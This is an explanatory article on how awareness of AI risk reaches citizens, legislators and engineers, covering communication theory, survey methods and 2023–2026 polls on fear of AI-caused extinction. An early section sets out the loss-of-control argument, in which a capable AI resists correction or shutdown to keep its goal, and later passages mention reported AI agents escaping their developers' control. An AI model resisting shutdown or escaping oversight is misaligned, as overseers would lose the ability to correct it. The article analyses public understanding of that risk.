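# How Public Understanding of AI Risk Spreads to the Public, Policymakers and Engineers

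## What has to spread, and to whom

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm. The term covers harms that have already happened, such as fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs, and harms that are forecast, the gravest of which is that people lose control of AI systems altogether. For most of the twentieth century, only a few novelists, mathematicians and computer scientists discussed loss of control. The idea has since reached newspapers, parliaments and the companies that build the systems. Researchers can study how it spread and what people made of it without first deciding how large the risk is, because these are questions about communication.

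### The claim

Developers build AI systems that pursue goals. A person states an outcome, and the system works out the steps. The core claim is that such systems may become better than people at most kinds of mental work, and that people may then be unable to control them.

That last part needs a separate argument. The usual one is that engineers cannot write down everything people care about, so the system's goal will differ somewhat from the one they intended. While the system is weak, they notice the difference and correct it. A system more capable than its overseers could prevent the correction, and it would have a reason to, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal. None of this requires the system to be malicious or conscious, although films usually portray it as both. Some critics doubt that such systems will arrive, others that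 they would have goals in the relevant sense, and others that engineers would fail to correct them in time.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) quotes the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes the future out of human hands. Bostrom's original 2002 definition, reproduced in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), already included outcomes that leave intelligent life in existence but "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A survey question about extinction therefore covers only part of existential risk.

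People can describe the present harms of AI from experience, but nobody has lived through the loss of control of a superintelligence. A pensioner who lost her savings to a cloned voice can tell a parliamentary committee about it, and police and courts already deal with fraud. Job loss is partly experience and partly forecast. Because people use the same words for all of these, two people can both say they worry about AI when one has scams in mind and the other the end of humanity.

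### Three audiences

Citizens can vote, complain, join campaigns and decline to buy AI products. Legislators and officials can make rules, pay for research and question companies. Practitioners, the researchers and engineers who design, train and deploy AI systems, can change how they build these systems or refuse to build them.

The public, policymakers and engineers need to understand the argument in different levels of detail. A voter can ask a candidate a sensible question about AI without knowing how anyone trains a model. A legislator needs enough detail to distinguish a rule that would constrain behavior from one that only sounds strict. An engineer most needs to understand the mechanism behind the risk, because that is what has to be fixed.

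The audiences also affect one another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites policymaking research finding that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome. A small group of well-briefed officials, or a well-funded lobby, can then decide a great deal without public pressure. Some of the paper's authors are campaigners who want the public to mobilise over AI, and the paper argues for this, but the finding about low-ranked issues does not depend on their aims.

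### From exposure to action

A person can hear a message and still stop at any of several points before acting on it. Dividing the process into six links makes it easier to identify where the person stopped.

| Link | What it means for one person | How a message about AI can fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The message reached them; *reach* is the number of people who saw or heard it | The film plays to people who already agree |
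| Awareness | They know that the claimed risk exists | They remember that a famous man gave a warning, but not what it was about |
| Comprehension | They can explain why people think the risk arises, whether or not they accept it | They think the worry is about robots that come to hate us |
| Concern | They say they are worried once somebody names the risk | They follow the argument and find it weak |
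| Salience | They rank the issue high among all the issues they care about | They worry about it, and vote on rents and hospitals |
| Action | They use whatever power their position gives them | They see nothing that someone like them could do |

The best way to test awareness is to ask people to name risks themselves, without giving them a list, because a question that mentions a risk makes them aware of it. Comprehension is separate from agreement, so an engineer can understand the whole argument for AI risk, reject it, and be unconcerned. Many people are concerned about AI risk without understanding the argument.

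Advertisers developed chains of this sort in the 1960s under the name "hierarchy of effects", and public health campaigners later borrowed them. The psychologist William McGuire's version runs from attention through comprehension to acceptance. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, a planning document for an American exercise campaign, explains that part of the audience drops out at each stage, so a campaign needs very high exposure to have any measurable effect on a population. *ParticipACTION*, an evaluation of a Canadian campaign aimed at the parents of inactive children, includes salience as a separate link.

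A campaign in Western Australia shows how an audience can shrink between knowing a message and intending to act on it. For four weeks in 2024, the campaign promoted the idea that taking part in the arts is good for mental health. Davies, Pescud and colleagues (2025), in *Good Arts, Good Mental Health®*, then surveyed 661 adults. About 24% knew the slogan. Of those, 49% understood it, 97% of those who understood it agreed with it, and 72% of those who agreed intended to act on it. That is about 8% of the people surveyed, even though hardly anyone disputed the message and it asked for two hours a week of something pleasant. The researchers considered the campaign a success. They measured intentions, so the number who acted may well be smaller.

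A message can also get people through several steps without changing their behaviour. The first phase of Make Healthy Normal, an anti-obesity campaign in New South Wales, taught people how much exercise the guidelines recommend but had no effect on how they behaved. In *From awareness to behaviour*, Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) tested the links between the steps from awareness to behaviour, using surveys from the campaign that followed the same people over a year. In most cases, people who had reached one step were more likely to have reached the next. Factual knowledge was among the weakest links. People who found the advertisements easy to understand were more likely to agree with the message, but their knowledge of the guidelines did not explain why. Confidence in being able to change was directly associated with trying to change.

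These are associations between survey answers, and people may skip steps or take them in a different order. Kite and colleagues cite one critic who wants advertisers to drop the model because nobody has validated it, and another who replies that it is only hard to test. It is safer to use the chain as a checklist for finding where a message failed than as a law about how people change their minds. Health campaigns are also an imperfect guide to AI, because they promote actions a person can take alone and immediately, while a citizen worried about AI mostly has to get other people to act.

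Even so, the same kind of break occurs with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet respondents in five countries ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. This break is between concern and salience. When the issue was jobs, the break came later. People in focus groups cared a great deal about their work, but they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the danger to politics. A campaigner who changes the frame (the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, children or extinction) may repair one link without strengthening the next.

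### The deficit model

Specialists often assume that people who do not share their view simply lack the facts. Researchers call this the deficit model. *Mapping mental models of science communication* dates the debate over it to the 1960s and notes that some of its key assumptions lack empirical support, since knowing more about a scientific issue may leave opinion unchanged or even polarise it. According to *Scientists' deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions*, most research on the matter finds that scientists still communicate with the public on this assumption.

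*Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a review by the US National Academies, explains why the model often fails, and each objection applies to AI.

- The science on a question is seldom settled. Experts on AI disagree about the risk, so there is no agreed body of fact to hand down.
- Messages rarely travel straight from scientist to listener. Media and interest groups pass them on for purposes of their own, and listeners judge them partly by whether they trust the source.
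- Facts alone do not tell anyone what to do. Two people who put the same odds on a catastrophe can still disagree about slowing development, because one cares more about the diseases that AI might help to cure.
- An explanation that works for one audience may fail with another, which matters when the audiences are as unlike as voters, ministers and engineers.

*Scientists' Prioritization of Communication Objectives for Public Engagement* describes knowledge as "rarely a dominant driver" of attitudes on issues such as climate change and vaccination. It gives more weight to whether people see decision-makers as fair, trustworthy and close to their own values. On that evidence, even a technically perfect explanation of AI risk would persuade few people if it came from a company they distrusted.

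The criticism has limits. People do sometimes lack information they could use, as the National Academies acknowledge. Much of the evidence also comes from long-running disputes over climate, vaccines and genetically modified food, in which many people took sides years ago. Someone hearing the argument about AI for the first time may be missing an explanation, but supplying one won't necessarily make them concerned, let alone lead them to act.

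### The two-step flow

If trust matters that much, so does who delivers the message. The classic answer comes from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues, who repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town during the 1940 presidential campaign. Few changed their minds. Those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers, as Lazarsfeld's student Elihu Katz (2022) recalls in *His Master's Voice*. The people who had influenced them seemed to follow the news more closely than they did. These findings led to the hypothesis of a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", ordinary people whom others listen to, and from them to everyone else. Katz and Lazarsfeld developed it in *Personal Influence* (1955), using a study of how women in Decatur, Illinois, made decisions about food, fashion, films and politics.

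The evidence Katz reviews in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) is more modest than the rule later summaries often draw from it, that people take their views from trusted acquaintances more than from the media. Katz judged that studies had largely corroborated the two-step hypothesis but considerably refined it. Two steps are probably too few, leaders and followers often swap roles, influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors, and influential people can lead resistance to a new idea as well as its adoption. Friends who agree may also have chosen each other because they already agreed.

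In one of the follow-up studies, Katz and two colleagues traced how doctors in four Midwestern towns adopted a new antibiotic. They used pharmacy records to date each doctor's first prescription and asked the doctors to name their closest colleagues. Doctors first heard about the drug from the company's salesman, then traded opinions with colleagues, and later found confirmation in a journal article. Adoption eventually accelerated among doctors whom colleagues named as friends, but never among isolated doctors. If engineers are like these doctors, a published warning alone will influence them less than conversations with colleagues.

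Some scholars doubt the importance of opinion leaders. *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* (Katz, 2015) recounts the sociologist Todd Gitlin's charge that opinion leaders merely disguise the power of the media, since they pass on what the media gave them. It also describes a rival "one-step" theory, in which online media tailor messages so closely to each person that nobody needs an intermediary. Katz himself came to think it more useful to ask who talks to whom about what than to look for leaders.

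### The argument before ChatGPT

The first warnings about AI came from fiction, by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, lists later warnings from pioneers of computing. Alan Turing gave one in 1951. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that it is difficult to make sure "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people actually want. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good added that a machine able to improve itself could do so repeatedly, and fast enough for people to lose control. These warnings contained most of the modern argument but reached almost no one. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* observes that for decades most people dismissed such fears as fantasy, partly because AI kept failing to deliver what its promoters had promised.

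In the 2000s the discussion of AI risk moved to mailing lists and blogs, where a small number of people argued about it at great length. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was central to much of this and founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. Many people in these communities understood the risk and were concerned about it, but few outsiders were listening.

Institutions and famous people changed that. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014 and became a bestseller. That October Elon Musk guessed in public that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In January 2015 Bill Gates said, more cautiously,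 that he was also concerned. Far more people probably heard Musk's remark than opened Bostrom's book, which would make this an early case of awareness spreading faster than understanding.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, also published an open letter. Many AI experts signed its statement that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely. The wording was mild enough that a researcher could sign it without believing in any catastrophe. That probably helped the letter circulate among practitioners, but it makes the signatures poor evidence of how many were worried. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a guide for university teachers, described superintelligence as likely to be a low-probability problem with extremely high stakes, and referred readers to an account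 of why many practitioners did not worry about it. The wider public had little to relate the argument to until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone with a browser could try a capable AI system.

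## How awareness, worry and understanding are measured

Most evidence about public opinion on AI risk comes from surveys, which can ask about the same danger in several ways. Respondents may name dangers unprompted, choose them from a list, judge how likely a named danger is, or say how worried they are about it. Only the unprompted format tests awareness. The choice of format alone can change the result by forty percentage points.

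### One spring, seven results

The clearest comparison comes from the United States in spring 2023, when three organisations asked adults about AI and human extinction within a few weeks of one another. The online pollster YouGov asked 20,810 people how worried they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that advises charities and funders, then surveyed 2,444 people to see whether YouGov's results would hold up under other wordings. A third set of answers appears in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the latest report from a Dutch non-profit that asks people to name likely causes of extinction without mentioning AI. ("Xrisk" is short for existential risk.)

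| What US adults answered, spring 2023 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI from a list as the single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% | Rethink Priorities |
| Thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Named AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of extinction | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
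| Worried at least a fair amount, in daily life, about AI's negative effects | 28% | Rethink Priorities |
| Thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% | YouGov, as Rethink Priorities reports it |
| Were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% | YouGov |

The 9% and the 22% come from the same people, so the longer period accounts for the whole difference. YouGov set no time limit, so respondents could be thinking as far ahead as the year 3000. It also gave doubters fewer answers to choose from. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which people who might have chosen YouGov's "somewhat likely" could pick instead.

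The 46% is harder to interpret because, as Rethink Priorities points out, people asked how concerned they are about extinction may answer with how likely they think it is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately about worry in daily life in its own survey, and 72% of respondents said they worried little or not at all.

How a survey describes AI may also affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities left out that phrase and found that 48% did. It also changed the answer options, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the phrase, but the phrase may bring to mind AI in films more than everyday uses such as spam filters.

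People may also hold back an opinion that they think sounds foolish. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. Some people may have been hiding the belief, or respondents may have been bad at guessing, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

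### The Existential Risk Observatory series

The Observatory has asked Americans its unprompted question five times, starting in December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants list three events, the most probable first, "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" alone does not qualify. About 300 people take part each time.

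| Wave | Aware | Rise since the wave before, in points | Points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 ± 5 | 1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 ± 5 | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 ± 6 | 0.45 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 10 ± 7 | 1.25 |

The margins in the table follow from the sample size. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give an answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 34% of 300 people, the margin is 5.4 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 39%. A change between two waves is affected by the sampling error in both. The margin was 4.8 points in December 2025 and 5.4 in August 2026, which combine to √(4.8² + 5.4²), or about 7 points, so the latest rise could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17.

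Over the whole period, awareness rose by 27 points, with a margin of error of 6, which is far more than chance would produce. The Observatory also tentatively suggests that the rise has sped up again to roughly its pace after ChatGPT appeared. Awareness grew by 1.25 points a month both then and in the latest period, compared with 0.45 between April 2024 and December 2025. But the difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1, so chance alone could have produced the acceleration. A sixth wave or a larger sample would help show whether it is real.

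The Observatory attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI agents that escaped their developers' control, though it makes clear that this is a guess. The guess is plausible because people answer an unprompted question with whatever is fresh in their minds. For the same reason, some of the rise may fade when the news does.

The question also misclassifies some people. Someone who has read Bostrom counts as unaware if they fill the available spaces with nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change because they think all three are likelier, while someone who types "robots" because of a film counts as aware. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 wave for the Observatory, calls the method rough and reports that some participants contradicted themselves or did not take every question seriously. He doubts that the percentage means much by itself and cares more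 about whether it is rising or falling.

### Volunteers and random samples

The 300 people are not a random sample of the population, which the 5-point margin requires. The Observatory recruits them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for payment, and accepts only adults who are fluent in English. People who regularly answer online questionnaires may well know more about AI than the general population. If so, 34% is too high for the country, and a larger sample from Prolific would reduce the margin without correcting the error.

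Rethink Priorities also recruits through Prolific, and its 2023 survey corrected for part of this. Its statisticians modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, sex and education, predicted the answer for each kind of person, and weighted each prediction by that group's share of the US population. This technique, multilevel regression and poststratification, works well for traits that a census records, but it can't correct for an interest in technology.

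A constant bias distorts estimates of change over time less than it distorts the results of a single survey, because it largely cancels out when surveys use the same method and recruit similar kinds of volunteers. Since 2022, researchers have run many studies about AI on the websites that recruit these volunteers, and regular participants may have picked up ideas there that the rest of the public has not.

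The more expensive alternative is a probability panel, for which the pollster chooses people at random and invites them, so that nobody can volunteer. Even then the sample never matches the population exactly, and pollsters correct it by giving some people more weight than others, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 Americans from such a panel in June and July 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.7 points. Weighting multiplied the variance by 1.67, which raised the margin to 2.7 × √1.67, or 3.5 points, about the same as for an unweighted random sample of 790 people.

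Polling companies acknowledge that the margin of error covers only sampling error. In the method note to a survey for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, Ipsos (2026) writes, "Sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls". Fox News notes alongside its own poll that the wording and order of questions can influence results.

### Britain and the Netherlands

Comparable figures from outside the United States are fewer and older. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name, unprompted, three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". About 9% wrote AI or robots. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). An early Observatory survey in the Netherlands found that 11% named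 AI, when the American figure was 7%.

A few months before the British survey, the Observatory had counted 15% of Americans as aware. This does not necessarily mean that Americans were more aware than Britons, because the Observatory counts "computers", which is not in Rethink Priorities' definition, and asks what *could* cause extinction, while Rethink Priorities asks what is most *likely* to. The British survey predates the events of 2026, so it cannot show whether awareness in Britain has risen since.

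The British surveys are most useful for comparing open questions with lists. In 2023 YouGov gave British adults a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. About 17% picked AI, nearly twice the share who later named it unprompted in a Rethink Priorities survey. Climate change went the other way, with 38% picking it from the list and 58% naming it unprompted. Rethink Priorities suggests that climate change scored lower on the list because YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two options each, whereas nearly everyone filled in all three blanks on its own form. That should have lowered every figure on YouGov's list, including AI's, so the higher figure for AI needs a separate explanation. Perhaps people had not thought of AI until they saw it listed and found it plausible, or perhaps they had thought of it but did not want to look silly by writing it down.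 Campaigners would need to tell people about the risk in the first case and show them that others share their concern in the second.

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to choose up to three causes from the same kind of list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, the same share as in Britain two years earlier.

### American polls since October 2025

Five national polls asked Americans directly about AI and human survival between October 2025 and October 2026. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results.

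Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) next, on 30 September. It had interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Ipsos conducted the last poll, surveying 2,545 people on its probability panel for ABC News and the *Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC's account of that poll.

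| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely; 53% in total after rounding |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | How large a risk there is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
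| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned; 73% in total |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | How high the risk of human extinction is as AI grows | 33% high risk |

Measured fear of extinction fell from 73% in late September 2026 to 33% in mid-October because the surveys asked different questions. Nothing happened in those two weeks that would explain such a large drop.

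A woman who believes there is a one in ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity could answer polls very differently without changing her mind. Quinnipiac would almost certainly count her as concerned, because a one in ten chance of extinction is a potential threat. YouGov would put her with the 47% who think extinction unlikely. In Politico's poll she might choose "moderate risk". In the ABC poll she would have to decide whether one in ten is "high" while also judging the risk that AI hacks into secure computers, which 73% called high. Her estimate is also close to what some experts say in public. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance was more than 10% within a decade. A person can therefore be nearly as worried as an expert and still tell a pollster that extinction is "not very likely".

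The choice of which answers to count matters as much as the question. A journalist can truthfully report from Politico's poll that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans see a risk that AI will destroy humanity, depending on whether the count stops at "almost certain", "significant" or "moderate". Right-leaning Blaze Media and left-leaning Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* both led with the widest count, 63%. The middle figure, 37%, is close to the 33% in the ABC poll, which asked for roughly the same degree of belief.

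Poll results also depend on whether people can say that they don't know. YouGov's list of predictions had no "not sure" column, although 13% had chosen that answer to the previous question, about AI's effect on humanity. Two Ipsos polls from autumn 2026 show how large the effect of such an option may be. In September, Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about AI's impact on society for Reuters. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% called it negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. Three weeks later, the ABC poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad while 42% said good. The positive share nearly quadrupled in a month of alarming news, probably because a great many people have no settled view and will lean one way or the other if a pollster makes them, rather than because opinions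 of AI improved.

Other polls from the same weeks covered related questions, which news reports easily confuse with the question of extinction. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but such harm could fall far short of ending humanity. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covered a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can hold that view even if they think loss of control will never happen.

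The number 73% has caused particular confusion because it turned up four times in a month, each time with a different meaning. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of people were concerned about human survival. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of hacking. In the Reuters poll, 73% worried that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 73% put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries.

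Wording seems to affect answers about jobs less than answers about extinction. In a May 2026 poll for CBS News (2026), 65% of 2,064 adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Annenberg later found that 58% expected a bad effect on employment, and in October 65% of the ABC sample saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. On extinction, the polls from May to October ranged from 27% to 73%. Part of the difference is that the job questions resemble one another more closely, but people have also seen others lose their jobs and have probably thought about job loss before a pollster calls.

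### How firm the answers are

Rethink Priorities worried that its 2023 questions might collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. The Yahoo/YouGov poll gives some reason to share that worry. In it, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". Everyone answered both questions, so at least 24% must have called both outcomes likely. These answers can be reconciled, since a system need not be smarter than people to escape their control, but it seems more likely that many people use "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". If so, the 53% counted as expecting AI to destroy humanity would include many who only think that it might.

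Annenberg could test directly how firmly people held their views, because 1,241 of its respondents had answered the same questions about four months earlier. It calculated how closely people's two answers matched, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that people kept their positions exactly. Expectations about AI's effect on the country scored 0.64, so the two sets of answers were clearly related, but many people had changed theirs. The national result barely changed, because shifts toward pessimism and optimism cancelled each other out. In the spring 42% expected a negative effect, and in the summer 39% did, a difference within the margin of error.

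Small changes in a headline figure call for the same caution. The Reuters poll's 39% was the highest since the series began in March, up from 36% in August. If both polls had margins of error of about 3 points, the 3-point rise has a margin of about 4, so the rise may be noise.

People can also say they are concerned about AI without making it a priority. In *The Argument*'s survey, more than a quarter of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters put it among their top two issues.

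### Testing what people understand

None of these figures measures whether people can explain why some expect AI to become dangerous. To find out, researchers can ask people to rate their own understanding, give them a quiz, or have them explain the reasons in their own words and score their answers.

Self-ratings are easy to collect but a poor measure of what people know about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, which could include anything from a homework scandal to warnings about the end of the world. According to CBS News, younger people are more likely than older people to say that they understand AI well, but it doesn't follow that they do.

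The best recent comparison between self-rated and tested knowledge is a University of Wisconsin survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). The report came out in June 2026, but the 2,519 adults surveyed answered online in October 2025, before most of the events that alarmed people the following summer. In one set of questions, respondents said how far they agreed with statements about hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up. Some of the statements were false.

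| Statement | Right answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | Agree | 74% |
| AI with an internet connection never makes things up | Disagree | 68% |
| AI may get a fact wrong when asked for one | Agree | 66% |
| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written | Disagree | 51% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way | Disagree | 49% |

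Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating, so more people passed the test than claimed to know the word. This is probably because more than half had seen an AI system give a wrong answer that sounded real, and people can learn from that without knowing the term. People evidently can underrate their own knowledge, although this compares a rating of one word with a test of what it stands for. The quiz may also slightly overstate people's knowledge. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, which raises their scores on true statements and lowers them on false ones, and the two lowest scores are both for false statements.

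The 49% in the last row matters most for AI risk. It is the share of the public who thought an AI system can go wrong without a bad person behind it. Another 15% thought it could not, and 36% neither agreed nor disagreed. On a related item, 42% agreed that generative AI (systems that produce text or images) "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. The argument about loss of control depends on systems that choose steps nobody specified, so a person who agrees with that statement will find the argument hard to follow. However, the wording is loose enough that an engineer might agree too, because people wrote the program and set its goal.

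Answers also depend on whom the question is about, and people seem to see AI as a greater danger to others than to themselves. In the same survey, 49% put the risk of AI to society in the top two of five categories, while 35% did so for the risk to the average American and 24% for the risk to themselves.

Whether people who know more about AI worry more about it depends on how surveys measure knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025) scored Americans on their knowledge of what current AI can do, and high scorers recognised the risks of advanced AI more readily and were more likely to favour strong regulation. The institute campaigns for such regulation, so independent replication would be useful. People who follow AI news may also learn the facts and the warnings from the same articles. When use of AI serves as the measure, more knowledge goes with less worry. In Annenberg's summer survey,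 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, against 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Neither survey supports the deficit model's expectation that facts will lead the public to one view.

A few polls hint at what people have in mind when they worry about AI. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS found the same order. Many of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they feared for human survival may have been thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, and then brought up *Terminator*, because "people relate to that". Nearly any poll would count him as concerned, but it would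 be hard to say about which risk.

Nobody knows how many people understand the case for existential risk. Scoring people's own explanations would measure this, but it is the method researchers have used least. There seems to be no published national survey that asks people to explain how AI could escape human control and scores their answers against the actual argument. Focus groups, such as those run by Trippenbach and colleagues, record people's own words, but too few people take part to estimate a national percentage.

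Such a survey would not be hard to design. The researcher would check each answer for the four steps of the argument: the system pursues a goal, the goal differs from the intended one, the system could prevent a correction, and it would have a reason to do so. The answer "The robots will start to hate us" contains none of them, while "It might decide we're in the way of what we told it to do" contains at least the first and part of the last.

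Answers are hard to score consistently, so two people should score each one separately, and the researcher should check that they agree more often than they would by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of answers on which the scorers agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each scorer finds the idea of a mismatched goal in 12% of answers, and they agree on 90% of all answers. Two people who each said "yes" at random 12% of the time would agree on 0.12² + 0.88², or 79%, of the answers. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79), or about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. When few people understand an argument, chance agreement is high, so the scorers have to agree on a very large share of answers to count those people reliably.

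The other obstacle is cost. Rethink Priorities wanted to include its open question about extinction in Pulse, its large regular survey, but decided against it because written answers take respondents too long and cost too much. For the smaller British survey, it had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, sort the answers into twenty categories and check its own sorting, and staff then reviewed the results by hand. They thought the model did very well but had not formally measured its accuracy. Telling "nuclear war" from "asteroid" is easier than deciding whether a sentence contains the second step of an argument, so researchers would need to measure the model's accuracy before relying on percentages from a survey of explanations.

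## How expert warnings become news

Most people learn about AI risk from the news, or from someone who follows the news, rather than from technical papers. What they know therefore depends on which warnings reporters cover and how much of each warning gets passed on.

### From a worry to a story

The argument that people could lose control of AI has changed little since the 1960s, so reporters need a recent event to make it news. That event can be an accident, a resignation, an open letter, or a blunt statement from someone in a senior position.

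An expert's warning is also more likely to become news if reporters already know the expert's name. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of thirty years of British and American coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Someone outside that group can have the same worry for years without appearing in a newspaper.

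Next, someone has to summarize the warning. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a 38-page essay about the dangers of very capable AI and gave it to the news site Axios before publishing it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) came out the same day as the essay, opened with his warning of "real danger", and probably had far more readers. Early access gives the outlet a head start on its rivals, and the writer gets a summary into circulation before others have had time to read the essay.

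Other outlets then repeat the claim and politicians react to it, which gives reporters a second story. In one case in November 2026, this took about a day. On a Sunday, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on social media that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. The same day, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists had to warn Congress before it regulated the industry, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered the post and the reactions in one article. Lower in the article, the statistician Will Fithian noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down, and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming.

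Nobody has to test the claim at any point in this cycle. A reporter can confirm that Wang wrote the post, but not that he is right about superintelligence.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the best-known theory of how news coverage affects its audience. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed it in 1972, after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in the 1968 presidential election. The voters ranked the issues in almost exactly the order of how much coverage each had received. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the news media have more influence over which issues people think about than over the opinions they hold.

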